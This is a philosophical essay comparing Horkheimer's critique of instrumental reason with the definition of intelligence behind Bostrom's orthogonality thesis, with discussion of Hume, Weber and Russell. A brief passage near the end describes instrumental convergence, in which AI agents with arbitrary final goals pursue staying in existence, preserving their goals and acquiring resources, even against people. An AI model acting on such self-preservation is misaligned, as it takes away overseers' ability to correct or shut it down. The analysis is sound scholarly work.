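# Horkheimer's subjective and objective reason and the concept of intelligence in the orthogonality thesis

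## What are the two ideas, and why compare them?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any ultimate goal. A machine could therefore outthink every human and still have no ultimate goal except making paperclips. By intelligence Bostrom meant, roughly, skill at finding means. Max Horkheimer (1947) had described a faculty that sounds very similar in *Eclipse of Reason*. He called it subjective reason, thinking that fits means to purposes without judging the purposes, and he regarded it as the remnant of an older and wider "objective" reason that could judge them. Bostrom thus built his definition of intelligence on something Horkheimer had seen as a symptom of decline, though he does not discuss Horkheimer when he sets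 out the thesis.

### The two authors

Horkheimer's father owned textile factories in Stuttgart and took him out of school in 1910 to work in the firm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Max Horkheimer*. Horkheimer began university studies only in 1919. In October 1930 he became director of the Institute of Social Research in Frankfurt, a privately endowed Marxist research centre. The Gestapo seized its building in 1933, and he led the Institute in exile, from 1934 at Columbia University in New York. In his essays of the early 1930s he blamed human misery on a society that was not rational enough, and he saw a planned economy as the remedy. By the 1940s he had become suspicious of reason itself, or at least of the form it had taken.

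*Eclipse of Reason* grew out of "Society and Reason", a series of lectures that Horkheimer gave at Columbia on five Thursdays from 3 February 1944. In *The Eclipse of Reason and the End of the Frankfurt School*, Schmidt (2007) reconstructed the book's history from letters. Horkheimer lectured in English, which he complained he had not mastered. In an opening that he later cut, he told his listeners that European socialists had once set rational planning against the anarchy of the market, and that rationality had since spread through human life further than they ever anticipated. Oxford University Press published the book in the spring of 1947. Horkheimer meant it to give American readers a digest of the philosophy that he and Theodor Adorno were developing in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*.

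Horkheimer's *Eclipse of Reason* sold poorly, and in 1952 a New York department store was selling off copies at two books for a dollar. Even the friendliest reviewer, the American philosopher Arthur Murphy, could not find in it a rational basis for judging a society's ends. The later German edition was titled *Zur Kritik der instrumentellen Vernunft* ("On the Critique of Instrumental Reason"). Readers now tend to associate Horkheimer with the phrase "instrumental reason", which means reason that serves only as a tool for purposes set by something else.

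Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher and the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, came to the subject through his worries about the far future. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, according to the biographical chapter *The Misfit Prodigy*, and by 2001 he was writing about existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The 2012 paper appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines*. His book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014 and sold well, unlike Horkheimer's. A column in Quanta Magazine credits it with giving prominence to the view that people must align AI systems with human values or face an existential risk.

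Many AI researchers were unimpressed at the time. One leading researcher, quoted in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), said they worried about the dangers of advanced AI no more than about overpopulation on Mars. The profile noted that AI systems could then barely guide a robot to open a door. This objection is about timing, but the orthogonality thesis describes which combinations of ability and aim are possible and does not forecast when capable machines will arrive.

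### Means and ends, facts and values

Suppose a woman wants to see her mother, who is in hospital in another town. She looks up the trains, buys a ticket for the 8.15 and sets an alarm for six. The alarm is a means of catching the train, and the train is a means of reaching the hospital. The chain ends with being with her mother, which she wants for its own sake.

AI researchers call the last link a final goal and the earlier ones instrumental goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) defines a final goal as one an agent values in its own right, and an instrumental goal as one it values only as a means to a final goal. The same journey can be any link in such a chain. If the woman's brother takes the same train because he hopes to stay in the will, the visit is an instrumental goal for him, though a stranger on the platform could not tell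 from watching them that their goals differ.

The woman can find out by reasoning that the 8.15 does not run on Sundays. Whether she ought to go at all is a different kind of question, particularly if her daughter has a school concert that afternoon. "The 8.15 arrives at ten" is a statement of fact that anyone can check from the platform, while "She ought to visit her mother" is a statement of value that no observation settles in the same way. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), complained that writers on morals move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. The train times, the mother's illness and even the mother's longing for company do not imply that the woman ought to go until someone adds that such things matter.

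By the 1940s some philosophers had gone beyond this complaint and denied that value statements can be true at all. Horkheimer's example is Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1944 that he could find no property in ethical judgments analogous to the truth of factual ones. Horkheimer observed that, on such a view, saying justice is better than injustice sounds as empty as saying an egg is better than milk. He also pointed out that Russell declared he would see what is horrible as horrible, although Russell's own theory, consistently applied, implies that no actions are horrible. This is a strong objection because it shows what accepting the theory would require us to give up, but it leaves open whether the theory is false.

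Whether moral claims can be objectively true and whether intelligence includes the ability to recognize them are separate questions that people easily confuse. Someone could hold that "she ought to visit her mother" is as true as anything in a train timetable, and still think that skill with timetables and seeing what one owes one's mother are different abilities. Bostrom's view is compatible with this position, since he allows that there may be objective moral facts but denies that an agent would need to grasp them to be intelligent.

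### Hume on reason and passion

The belief that reason ought to master the passions goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*, as Mattey points out in his commentary on Hume's *Of the influencing motives of the will*. Hume argued the reverse. He distinguished two sorts of reasoning. One works out relations between ideas, as arithmetic does, and nobody acts on a sum alone. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what will pay his debt. The other sort traces causes and effects, and it moves us only if we already care about one of the things it connects. A woman who learns that the 8.15 goes to the hospital town is moved by this only because she wants to be there. If reason cannot start an action, Hume argued, it cannot stop one either, since only an opposite impulse could do that and reason produces none. He therefore wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of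 the passions".

A second argument supports the first. A belief can be false because it represents something and may fail to match it. A passion such as anger doesn't represent anything. It is a condition a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, so it cannot be false or contradict reason. We can therefore call a desire unreasonable in only two cases. In one, it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, as when the woman longs to be at her mother's bedside but her mother went home yesterday. In the other, the person chooses means that will not work, as when the 8.15 turns out to go to the coast. Even then, Hume thought, the judgment is at fault, not the desire. In his notorious example, a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does nothing contrary to reason, and neither does a man who knowingly prefers his own lesser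 good to his greater.

Deliberation does not feel like this, and Hume offered an explanation. He held that some desires, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, are so calm that we mistake them for reason. On this account, when the woman tells herself that going is the only reasonable thing to do, she is noticing a calm desire. Anyone who argues that reason can judge ends must answer Hume on this point, because he explains away the experience they would most naturally cite as evidence.

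Bostrom supports the orthogonality thesis partly with Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. On that view, a machine that came to believe every moral truth would not for that reason start to behave well. But Bostrom holds that the thesis could be true even if Hume were wrong, for instance if an agent had a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced.

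### Weber, and Horkheimer's footnote

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) gave reason a larger role. Near the beginning of *Economy and Society*, he divided social action into four kinds: one driven by habit, one driven by emotion, and two that are rational. In purposive-rational action (*zweckrational*), a person weighs ends, means and side effects against one another. In value-rational action (*wertrational*), a person does something because they believe it is right in itself, whatever the consequences. The woman acts in the first way if she compares the train with the car, considers the day's work she would miss and decides that Saturday would do as well. She acts in the second way if she goes because she believes a daughter belongs at her mother's bedside, even though the doctors have told her that her mother will not recognise her. Weber also used the concept of rationality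 in other ways, and Kalberg's *Max Weber's Types of Rationality* identifies four types in Weber's writings.

Horkheimer thought that modern thought lacked a form of reason that attends to ends, and he did not think Weber had supplied one, although Weber's value rationality looks like one at first. The first footnote of *Eclipse of Reason* discusses "functional and substantial rationality", a pair of terms Horkheimer attributed to "the Max Weber school", rather than Weber's two terms for action. He granted that this pair resembles his own distinction to a certain degree, but objected that Weber had no conception of any rationality, even a "substantial" one, by which a person can discriminate one end from another. If our drives and ultimate decisions are irrational from the outset, substantial rationality can only bring conduct into line with a choice that reason did not make, so it is functional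 too.

The objection also applies fairly easily to value rationality. The woman can work out, by thinking hard, what her conviction about daughters demands of her and whether she has been living up to it. But in Weber's scheme, she cannot establish by reason that the duty to a sick mother outranks the duty to a child who is singing that afternoon.

Weber would probably have accepted this as a description. In "Science as a Vocation", the lecture that Horkheimer's footnote cites, he argued that scholarship can show people what their values commit them to but cannot decide between conflicting values. He thought honesty required admitting this. Horkheimer admired the work of Weber and his followers on bureaucracy, but he called Weber's pessimism about reason a stepping-stone towards philosophy and science no longer trying to say what human beings should aim at. The two roughly agreed on what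 reason could do as their contemporaries practised it, but disagreed about whether it could ever do more.

### The question

Bostrom's thesis raises much the same difference, and writers on AI have noticed some of its philosophical background. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) cites Weber and Bostrom together for the statement that instrumental rationality is implicit in the definition of intelligence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) uses Hume's remark about the passions to support a practical warning that a highly intelligent machine will not realize on its own that computing the decimals of pi is a silly goal and take up art instead. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) places Bostrom near Hume and at odds with the moral philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, who hope that moral insight might result from the capacity for instrumental reason. Højme's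 *Whose Survival?* (2019) has already used Horkheimer and Adorno's account of the Enlightenment to criticize Bostrom, though for his concern with existential risk rather than for the orthogonality thesis.

Horkheimer's book raises a doubt about the concept of intelligence behind Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If intelligence is by nature indifferent to ends, a very capable machine may have any goal at all. But the thesis may apply less broadly than it seems to if only one reduced form of reason is indifferent to ends.

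Researchers were still taking both sides in 2026. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) treats intelligence as the capacity to optimise within a given goal, and wisdom as a separate capacity to question whether the goal is worth the effort. The journey planner on the woman's phone has a little intelligence and no wisdom. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues the opposite. It says that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Evolved intelligence therefore has values from the start, and the paper considers a superintelligence devoted to paperclips highly unrealistic. This argument is based on how living things came to reason, and machines have a different history. Bostrom's claim is also about which minds are possible, so this evidence counts more directly against the likelihood of such a machine than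 against its possibility.

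## What did Horkheimer mean by subjective and objective reason?

Schmidt reports that Horkheimer and his colleagues considered and rejected *Objective and Subjective Reason* as the title of *Eclipse of Reason*, though it would have described the first chapter exactly. That chapter, "Means and Ends", begins with an ordinary man being asked to explain what reason is. The question embarrasses him because the answer seems too obvious to need stating. When pressed, he says that reasonable things are useful things, and that a reasonable man can decide what is useful to him. Horkheimer thought this answer might well be naive, but he also saw it as a symptom of a profound change in Western thought, and he took the first of his two definitions from it.

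### Reason as skill with means

Horkheimer defined subjective reason as the "faculty of classification, inference, and deduction, no matter what the specific content". He also described it as the ability to calculate probabilities and so to fit the right means to a given end. He called it "subjective" because, on this view, only a thinking subject can have reason in the full sense. If we call a tax system reasonable, we mean that people have applied their skill in calculating to it. "Subjective" does not mean biased or a matter of taste here, since a correct sum is also a product of subjective reason.

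Horkheimer gave the everyday example of a traffic court judge who asks whether you drove reasonably. The judge wants to know if you did everything in your power to protect life and property and to obey the law. The judge assumes that these things matter and examines only whether your driving served them.

It follows that no aim is reasonable in itself. The woman from the last section has to choose between visiting her mother in hospital and hearing her daughter sing. She can compare the two only if both serve some further aim, such as keeping the family on good terms. She can then work out which would serve it better, but she is now treating both as means. If she wants each for its own sake, she cannot choose between them by reasoning.

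According to Horkheimer, people who think of reason as subjective do sometimes call an end reasonable, by which they mean that it helps to preserve the individual or the community on which the individual depends. An official who designs pensions for a whole nation is still using subjective reason if their only concern is whether the scheme will keep society stable. This link to self-preservation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the definition, because the ability to fit means to any end does not itself favour survival. Someone with that ability can plan a suicide as competently as an escape. Horkheimer seems to have been describing both an ability that is neutral between ends and the habits of people who use it mostly to look after themselves. The difference matters for his argument about dictatorship.

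### Reason as an order in the world

Horkheimer wrote that the opposite view prevailed for a long time. Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists of the decades around 1800 believed that reason exists in nature, in social institutions and in the relations between people, as well as in the mind. Horkheimer called this objective reason. These philosophers tried to work out a hierarchy of all beings, including human beings and their aims, and they judged how reasonable a person's life was by how well it harmonised with the whole.

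The definition of objective reason contains three claims: that reality has a rational order, that this order ranks ends, and that we can measure a life by it. Horkheimer's example, Plato's *Republic*, makes all three. In it, Glaucon asks Socrates why anyone with a ring of invisibility should be just. If the ring's owner wants other people's money and nobody can catch him, subjective reason provides no objection to stealing it.

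Plato begins his answer by claiming that unchanging Forms lie behind the changing things we see. The highest is the Form of the Good, which makes the others intelligible much as the sun makes objects visible. He ranks ends by comparing the lover of wisdom with the lover of honour and the lover of gain. Each praises his own pleasures, but Plato trusts the lover of wisdom because only he has tasted all three kinds. Plato judges lives by the order of the soul, which is good when reason governs the appetites. The tyrant, whose appetites govern him, lives the most wretched life of all, however much he gets. So the thief with the ring has damaged what he most needs, a well-ordered soul. Horkheimer stressed that Plato wanted the *Republic* to prove that someone who lives by objective reason also lives happily. The highest ambition of believers in objective reason was to reconcile people's own interests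 with the order of things.

One can hold some of these claims without the others. A physicist may think that nature has an intelligible order but deny that this order makes some things better than others. Someone else may be sure that saving a life is a better end than collecting stamps and have no view about the structure of the universe. Horkheimer gave examples that seem to need very little theory: a child or an animal about to drown, a starving population, a sick person. He wrote that such situations call for a definite course of action, whatever the onlooker wants.

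These examples are the most persuasive part of his account, but he did not think they were enough on their own. Each is only a segment of reality, and we may have to neglect it for the sake of a more comprehensive structure. A doctor on the way to a village with cholera may have to pass by a sick man on the road. To know when this is right, we need to know the larger order, and Horkheimer did not give a method for finding it. He said that it is accessible to anyone who makes the effort of dialectical thinking, by which he roughly meant working through the contradictions in existing ideas. But two people can make that effort and still disagree about whether the doctor should stop.

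In the same passage, Horkheimer also used "objective reason" to mean the ability to grasp that order, as well as the order itself. In this second sense, objective reason is something a mind has, as subjective reason is. A person who has it can see that the drowning child must be helped, and can also calculate how far the rope will reach.

Horkheimer had been less sympathetic to this tradition in the 1930s. Shea (2021), in *Postmetaphysical Conundrums*, discusses Horkheimer's essays from that decade, which describe the metaphysician as someone who tries to make his life depend on insight into the ultimate ground of things. Horkheimer objected that such insight would require knowledge of the infinite, which finite people do not have, and that the search for it distracts them from the misery around them. His view had only partly changed by 1947. He remarked in passing that the old concepts sound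 mythological today, and one of his reviewers, John Everett, noticed that he expresses reservations about the reactionary side of objective reason at the end of the book. The definition describes what earlier philosophers believed, and Horkheimer could regret the loss of that belief without sharing all of it.

### The part and the whole

Horkheimer wrote that the older concept of reason "never precluded subjective reason" but regarded it as a partial, limited expression of a wider rationality. He also pointed out that the words for reason had always referred to something people do. The Greek *logos*, for example, comes from a verb meaning "to say". The subjective and objective aspects of reason were both present from the beginning, and the subjective one came to dominate only through a long process.

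A doctor calculating a dose illustrates Horkheimer's distinction. On the older view, objective reason, the calculation is only part of what makes the act reasonable. The act as a whole is reasonable because healing is among the ends worth pursuing. On the newer view, subjective reason, only the calculation can be assessed, so a poisoner who gets the dose right is just as reasonable as the doctor. In the first book of the *Republic*, Socrates remarks that whoever is best at guarding against a disease is also best at giving it to someone. Plato therefore recognised that skill with means can serve good or bad ends, but he did not think that such skill was the whole of reason.

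Socrates is also Horkheimer's example of both aspects of reason in one person. Socrates used his own thinking to question the most sacred beliefs of Athens, and so helped to make the individual the judge of good and evil. But he thought his conclusions reflected the true nature of things. Horkheimer contrasted him with the other Sophists, the professional teachers of argument, who in his view had already reduced reason to a tool for personal and professional interests. Unlike the traffic judge, who asks whether a driver obeyed the law, Socrates asked what made a law worth obeying, and the Athenians put him to death.

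It would be unfair to read Horkheimer as an enemy of logic or calculation, because his complaint is that people have mistaken a part of reason for all of it. Early in 1946 he worried that the book hid this and would lead readers to treat the two kinds of reason as rivals. According to Schmidt, he wrote to his colleague Leo Lowenthal that it opposed subject to object so directly that his philosophy looked static and dogmatic.

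Still, the claim about part and whole concerns what Plato and others believed, and it does not show that they were right. Someone could agree that Plato considered calculation one part of reason but argue that it was the only part he described correctly.

### How reason became formal, and then an instrument

Horkheimer called the change both subjectivization and formalization, and said in a note that he would treat the two terms as practically equivalent. Subjectivization emphasises that people stop looking for reason in the world and find it only in the mind. Formalization emphasises that their concept of reason loses all content about what is good and keeps only rules for inferring and calculating. For instance, "Treat like cases alike" is a formal rule that requires only consistency, so a judge in a slave state can follow it perfectly by treating all slaves alike.

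The change came from reasoning itself, not from hostility to reason. In his 1941 essay *The End of Reason*, Horkheimer observed that the concept of reason had included criticism from the beginning. Rationalist philosophers had made rigour, clarity and distinctness the tests of knowledge, and sceptics then used the same tests against the rationalists. In *Reason Against Itself*, a lecture to the American Philosophical Association in December 1946, Horkheimer described how Plato had undermined Homer's gods and scientific thinkers had then undermined Plato's Forms no less efficiently. People who have given up the gods for lack of evidence will eventually ask what evidence there is for natural rights.

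Once people regard reason as purely formal, they can use it only for purposes that come from elsewhere. This is what Horkheimer meant by saying that reason has become an instrument. Positivists held that science is the only source of knowledge, and that a statement which no observation could confirm tells us nothing about the world. On this view, reasoning consists of logic applied to data, and "freedom is better than oppression" is neither. Horkheimer therefore associated positivism with the formal side of this change, reason's lack of any relation to content. Pragmatists, such as the American philosopher John Dewey, explained ideas by what people do with them, and held that thinking begins when someone has a problem to solve. Horkheimer associated them with the instrumental side, because he thought they left it to others to say which problems were worth solving. In his terms, reason surrenders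 to "heteronomous contents", meaning contents that come from outside reason.

Horkheimer thought that the change affects ordinary concepts as well as moral ones. He wrote that concepts have become summaries of what several specimens have in common, and so serve as labour-saving devices. If "hospital" is only an abbreviation for buildings with beds, doctors and operating theatres, a place that turns away the dying because they cannot pay is as much a hospital as any other. People who used the concept in an older way could have said that such a place fails to be what a hospital should be. Horkheimer granted that mathematicians save a great deal of effort by using symbols without thinking through every step behind them, and that industry could not expand without such mechanization. But he objected when it became the normal way for minds to work. Elsewhere in the book, he compared subjective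 reason in this state to a razor blade sharpened too often, and wrote that it has lost the power to discover anything new, and with it even its subjectivity.

Scientists were Horkheimer's clearest example of people who work this way. Science, he told philosophers in 1946, "is devoted to means, whatever end may be served". A scholar who protests against the use of his findings speaks as a citizen, not as a scientist. A chemist can establish that a gas kills within minutes, but if she adds that nobody should use it on people, her colleagues will regard this as her private opinion, even if they strongly agree.

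Horkheimer's account of positivism is blunt but recognisable. His account of pragmatism is weaker, and the way he came to write it helps explain why. Schmidt found that Horkheimer knew rather little about pragmatism when he gave the lectures behind the book. After the first lecture, a listener suggested that Dewey's philosophy of experience might offer a way out of the impasse he had described. Horkheimer answered by comparing Dewey with the French philosopher Henri Bergson, whom he had criticised years before. The book's long discussion of pragmatism was among the last parts he wrote, and he added it because the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who read the manuscript for Oxford University Press, had asked for it. Horkheimer then reported that he had read "not a few of these native products" and felt like an expert.

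The reviewers did not agree that Dewey was one. Everett objected that Horkheimer had overlooked Dewey's social philosophy, which rests on an ethic of self-realization. If Everett is right, Dewey had a good deal to say about which ends are worth having. But Arthur Murphy, who was sympathetic to pragmatism, had argued in 1943 that its leaders were so wary of claims about reality that they weakened their theory of truth and exposed themselves to the charge of relativism. Horkheimer may have found a real weakness in pragmatism, but he was wrong to treat Dewey as having no view about ends. The concept of instrumental reason does not depend on Dewey in any case, since people can use reason as a mere tool whether or not a school of philosophy recommends it.

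### The argument about dictatorship

Horkheimer thought that a society which understands reason in this subjective sense is in political danger. If reasoning can only find means, he argued, it cannot show that any goal is desirable in itself. People may still want justice, equality and tolerance, and may have written them into constitutions, but they cannot claim that these ideals are closer to the truth than their opposites. Support for democracy then depends on people's interests, which change with economic conditions. While markets were free, he wrote, many people accepted institutions based on human rights because these were a good instrument for controlling the government and keeping the peace.

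Suppose that powerful economic groups come to find a dictatorship more useful. Nobody can raise an objection to their plan founded on reason. One can warn them that it may fail or that the dictator may turn on them, but this is only advice to be careful. If the plan is likely to work, Horkheimer wrote, they "would simply be foolish" to pass it up. The claim that dictatorship is bad is then rationally valid only for those who do not benefit from it. A tyrant who judges himself by subjective reason has done well if he has got everything he wanted, whereas Plato thought a tyrant lives miserably whatever he owns, because his soul is in disorder.

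The first half of this argument is sound, because if reason cannot assess ends, it cannot condemn the end that these groups have chosen. But on the strict definition, it is foolish to choose means that do not serve one's ends, so a banker who cares about other people's freedom would be foolish to pay for its abolition. The groups are "foolish" to hold back only if they want nothing except their own advantage, and the definition does not require that. Horkheimer relied here on his remark that people who reason subjectively take self-preservation as their standard. That may have been a fair description of many industrialists, but it does not follow from the idea that reason finds means.

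He also said, correctly, that the people's interests offer no guarantee against tyranny, but objective reason never offered one either. Horkheimer conceded that reason "has never really directed social reality". Plato gave all power in his ideal city to philosophers. In the 1930s, as Shea points out, Horkheimer had complained that ruling classes present their own interests as principles that agree with the eternal nature of the world. A dictator can claim to serve the rational order of things as easily as a democrat can. A defender of objective reason can reply that the dictator's subjects can at least try to show that his claim is false, which they could not do if no claim about ends were true or false.

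Glenn Negley, the book's harshest reviewer, attacked the underlying idea that formal reason can serve "the most diabolical social forces". He cited a report on research in the Third Reich which, according to Schmidt, had found that no study using unethical methods was of even routine interest. This evidence misses the point, because the German state had applied sound chemistry and engineering to mass murder, even if its cruel experiments produced no useful science. Horkheimer had said in the 1946 lecture that people had applied science "down to the last details of the murder factories".

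An argument from consequences cannot show that a theory is false. Perhaps reason really is only skill in choosing means, and people who want to resist dictators will have to manage without its help. Horkheimer can show that accepting the theory has bad consequences, but how bad they are depends on how well someone who accepts it can still oppose cruelty.

### Russell and the subjectivist's reply

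Bertrand Russell is a good test case, because he accepted the theory and opposed a great deal of cruelty. Horkheimer thought that Russell's promise to see what is horrible as horrible conflicted with Russell's own theory of ethics, but he admired him for it and credited him with "the courage of inconsistency". Russell had even defended inconsistency in general, arguing that an inconsistent system may contain less falsehood than a consistent one. Horkheimer argued that if Russell had been consistent, he would have had to call the evil he saw an illusion.

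Calling this an illusion goes too far, because an illusion is a false appearance, like a stick that looks bent in water. If ethical judgments have no property like truth, they have no property like falsehood either, so Russell's horror at a massacre cannot be a mistake about the massacre. Horkheimer's objection to the wording is better. "What is horrible" suggests that the thing was horrible before Russell looked at it, which Russell's theory does not allow him to mean. He could say instead that he will not let anyone talk him out of his horror. That would be consistent and even admirable, but it would describe Russell rather than the massacre.

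Horkheimer found the same pattern in Voltaire, whom he quoted as saying that God gave human beings a principle of universal reason, as he gave feathers to birds and fur to bears, and that it shows itself in our sense of justice and pity. Voltaire also accepted John Locke's theory of knowledge, which rejects innate ideas. He thus followed Locke about knowledge and Locke's critic Leibniz about morals, and did not notice the conflict. Two such cases suggest that humane people find it very hard to stop believing in moral truth. They do not show that the belief is correct, since people also find it hard to stop believing that a coin is due to land tails after five heads.

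A subjectivist need not be inconsistent, however. She can hate cruelty and vote, march and if necessary fight against it without calling cruel people irrational. Irrationality is only one ground for criticism, and a torturer may reason flawlessly and still deserve criticism for his cruelty. Hume considered benevolence itself a passion, and someone who jumps into a river to save a child has not usually derived the value of the child's life from anything.

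Horkheimer once held a similar position. In a 1933 essay discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that people's striving for happiness is "a natural fact requiring no justification". He believed that this desire can extend to the happiness of others, as compassion, and that a more rational organisation of society would help to satisfy it. In the terms he used in 1947, the desire supplied the end and reason supplied the means, yet he was not indifferent to suffering when he held this view.

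The reply therefore refutes the suggestion that subjectivists must be half-hearted or must regard evil as unreal. It is weaker against the argument about dictatorship, which concerns what one can say to people who do not share one's feelings. A subjectivist can tell a pitiless official what happens in the prisons and point out that he would not want it for his own son. If he still feels nothing, she can fight him, but on her theory he has made no mistake. Believers in objective reason would say that he has. He might ignore them too, so the practical difference may be small in his case. It could be larger for a wavering colleague who wants to know whether his own reluctance is an insight or just squeamishness.

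Horkheimer's deeper fear was that feelings would not last once people stopped regarding them as true. In 1946, with Germany in mind, he said that old and intelligent nations had shed their humanistic culture overnight. But this example does not clearly support him. By his own account, German idealism was one of the great philosophies of objective reason, while the subjective view had been common among English thinkers since Locke, yet it was Germany that became a dictatorship. He could answer that by 1933 Germans had for decades been reciting their ideals without believing them. Confirming this would require evidence about what Germans believed before 1933, which the chapter does not provide.

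## What does Bostrom mean by intelligence, and what does the orthogonality thesis claim?

Horkheimer worried about what people would do once they no longer believed that reason could judge their ends, whereas Bostrom worries that people will trust a machine because it is intelligent. He thinks we tend to associate great intelligence with wisdom and benevolence because we know only one highly intelligent species. He counts the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill as close neighbours in the space of all possible minds, however different they may seem, because their brains had the same layers and the same types of neuron. An artificial mind could differ from both of them far more than they differed from each other.

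Bostrom borrowed an illustration from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably found the woman attractive and did not ask whether a giant insect would. Bostrom thought people make a similar mistake when they expect a machine to want what they would want. A machine has no evolutionary past that would make it care about food, injury or its reputation. Its only fundamental aim might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

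### The definition and the thesis

Bostrom first equates intelligence "roughly" with the capacity for instrumental reasoning. Later in the paper he describes it as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The sand-counter would have to predict the tides, plan which stretch of beach to survey first and work out whether cameras are quicker than sieves. A machine that did these things better would be more intelligent in Bostrom's sense, even if nobody had any use for the total.

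Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis as follows: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ..." In other words, "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". An agent whose final goal is to count grains of sand, for example, could be dim or brilliant. Orthogonal axes are at right angles, so you can move along one without moving along the other, just as you can walk north without getting any further east. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, where every point stands for a logically possible artificial agent. The picture is loose, because goals have no natural order along a line.

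Bostrom changed the wording of the thesis slightly in his book *Superintelligence*. The blog post *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) compares the two texts and shows that he dropped the clause about axes and free variation but left the second sentence unchanged. In 2012 he had also described the constraints on the thesis as "weak", while in the book he wrote only that one could add some qualifications. The arguments hardly changed, according to the review *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014).

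The book is less consistent about intelligence. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three conceptions in it: the ability to perform most of the cognitive tasks that humans can, general mental effectiveness, which varies along one dimension, and skill at means-end reasoning. The orthogonality thesis uses only the third. It would be harder to defend with the first, because working out what is worth doing is arguably a cognitive task that humans can perform.

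### One rule, two agents

Economists and AI researchers often express means-end reasoning as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. An agent considers each action open to it. For every outcome that might follow, it multiplies the probability P of that outcome by its utility U, a number for how much the agent values it. It then adds up the products and picks the action with the highest sum:

expected utility of an action = sum over all outcomes of P(outcome given action) × U(outcome)

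Suppose a factory has two levers. Lever A yields bandages with probability 0.9 and bullets with probability 0.1. Lever B yields bandages with probability 0.2 and bullets with probability 0.8. An agent that values only bandages assigns them a utility of 1 and bullets a utility of 0. For this agent, lever A is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and lever B is worth 0.2, so it pulls A. An agent that values only bullets reverses the utilities, so A is worth 0.1 and B is worth 0.8, and it pulls B. Both agents use the same probabilities and choose the lever with the higher expected utility, and neither has made a mistake.

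Suppose an electrician crosses the wires, so that each lever does what the other used to do. A less intelligent agent keeps pulling the same lever, while a more intelligent one notices the change, corrects its probabilities and switches levers, whichever product it wants. Learning about the change alters P, and therefore the agent's action, but not U. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense improves the agent's probabilities, and may also help it find a third lever that nobody else had thought of.

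The rule contains no step at which the agent examines U. The agent can replace its utilities only if doing so scores well by the utilities it already has. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose goals others can inspect. It might make keeping its promises a final goal because others would then be willing to make deals with it, and those deals would serve its existing goals.

The calculation illustrates the thesis but cannot prove it, because it assumes an agent whose values are a separate list of numbers. A critic may doubt that every capable mind works like that.

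### What the hedges allow

"More or less" covers a few exceptions that Bostrom grants. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complex motivations. An agent may also need to connect a goal to the way it makes decisions before we can say that it has the goal. For example, taping the Ten Commandments to a robot's back would not give it a motive to obey them. Making this connection takes processing power and perhaps intelligence.

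The other exception concerns minds that can modify themselves. Such a mind would probably not stay intelligent for long if it urgently wanted to be stupid. An agent that didn't want to be stupid might also give up some of its intelligence if the drawbacks of thinking outweighed the benefits. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

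*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* objects that these exceptions are larger than Bostrom suggests. It argues that they defeat the thesis, because limited memory rules out innumerable goals, and logic and physics rule out innumerable others that would undermine themselves. This is a fair criticism of "freely vary", a phrase the book no longer contains, but it is less damaging to the rest of the thesis. The memory limit applies mainly to minds with little capacity, and self-undermining goals, such as a wish to be stupid, are unusual. Bostrom was concerned with highly intelligent machines, and neither exception rules out one whose goal is to count grains of sand.

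"In principle" is the more important hedge, and Bostrom explains it in his fourth footnote. The thesis implies that most combinations of intelligence and final goal are logically possible, but not that it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence.

The word "orthogonal" makes this easy to forget. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* calls it a poor choice of name because many readers take it to mean "uncorrelated". They then think Bostrom is saying that intelligence and good goals are statistically unrelated in the machines people will actually build, which would make a well-behaved machine extremely unlikely. The thesis does not support that much stronger claim. Even if every combination of intelligence and goals is possible, intelligent machines could still nearly always turn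 out kind, for instance because their designers took care.

Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom says that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the decimals of pi, than one with human-like values. This may be right, but it needs support from engineering. The orthogonality thesis alone implies only that we can't infer from a machine's great intelligence that it must have good aims.

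The orthogonality thesis also applies only to final goals. Bostrom's companion claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same instrumental ones, such as staying in existence, keeping their present goals and acquiring resources. The bandage agent and the bullet agent both need electricity, and neither can make anything if someone switches it off. So a machine whose only final goal is to calculate decimals of pi could still compete with people for land and electricity. We could partly predict its behaviour even though its intelligence did not determine its final goal.

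### Why "intelligence" and not "rationality"

Bostrom avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for a "normatively thicker" concept, one that includes standards for what a person ought to want. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* illustrates the difference with a man whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. A philosopher might call him irrational, while an economist would call him as rational as anyone else, provided that his preferences are consistent and he acts on them. Bostrom's concept is closer to the economist's, but it also requires skill at achieving goals, which a man with consistent preferences may lack.

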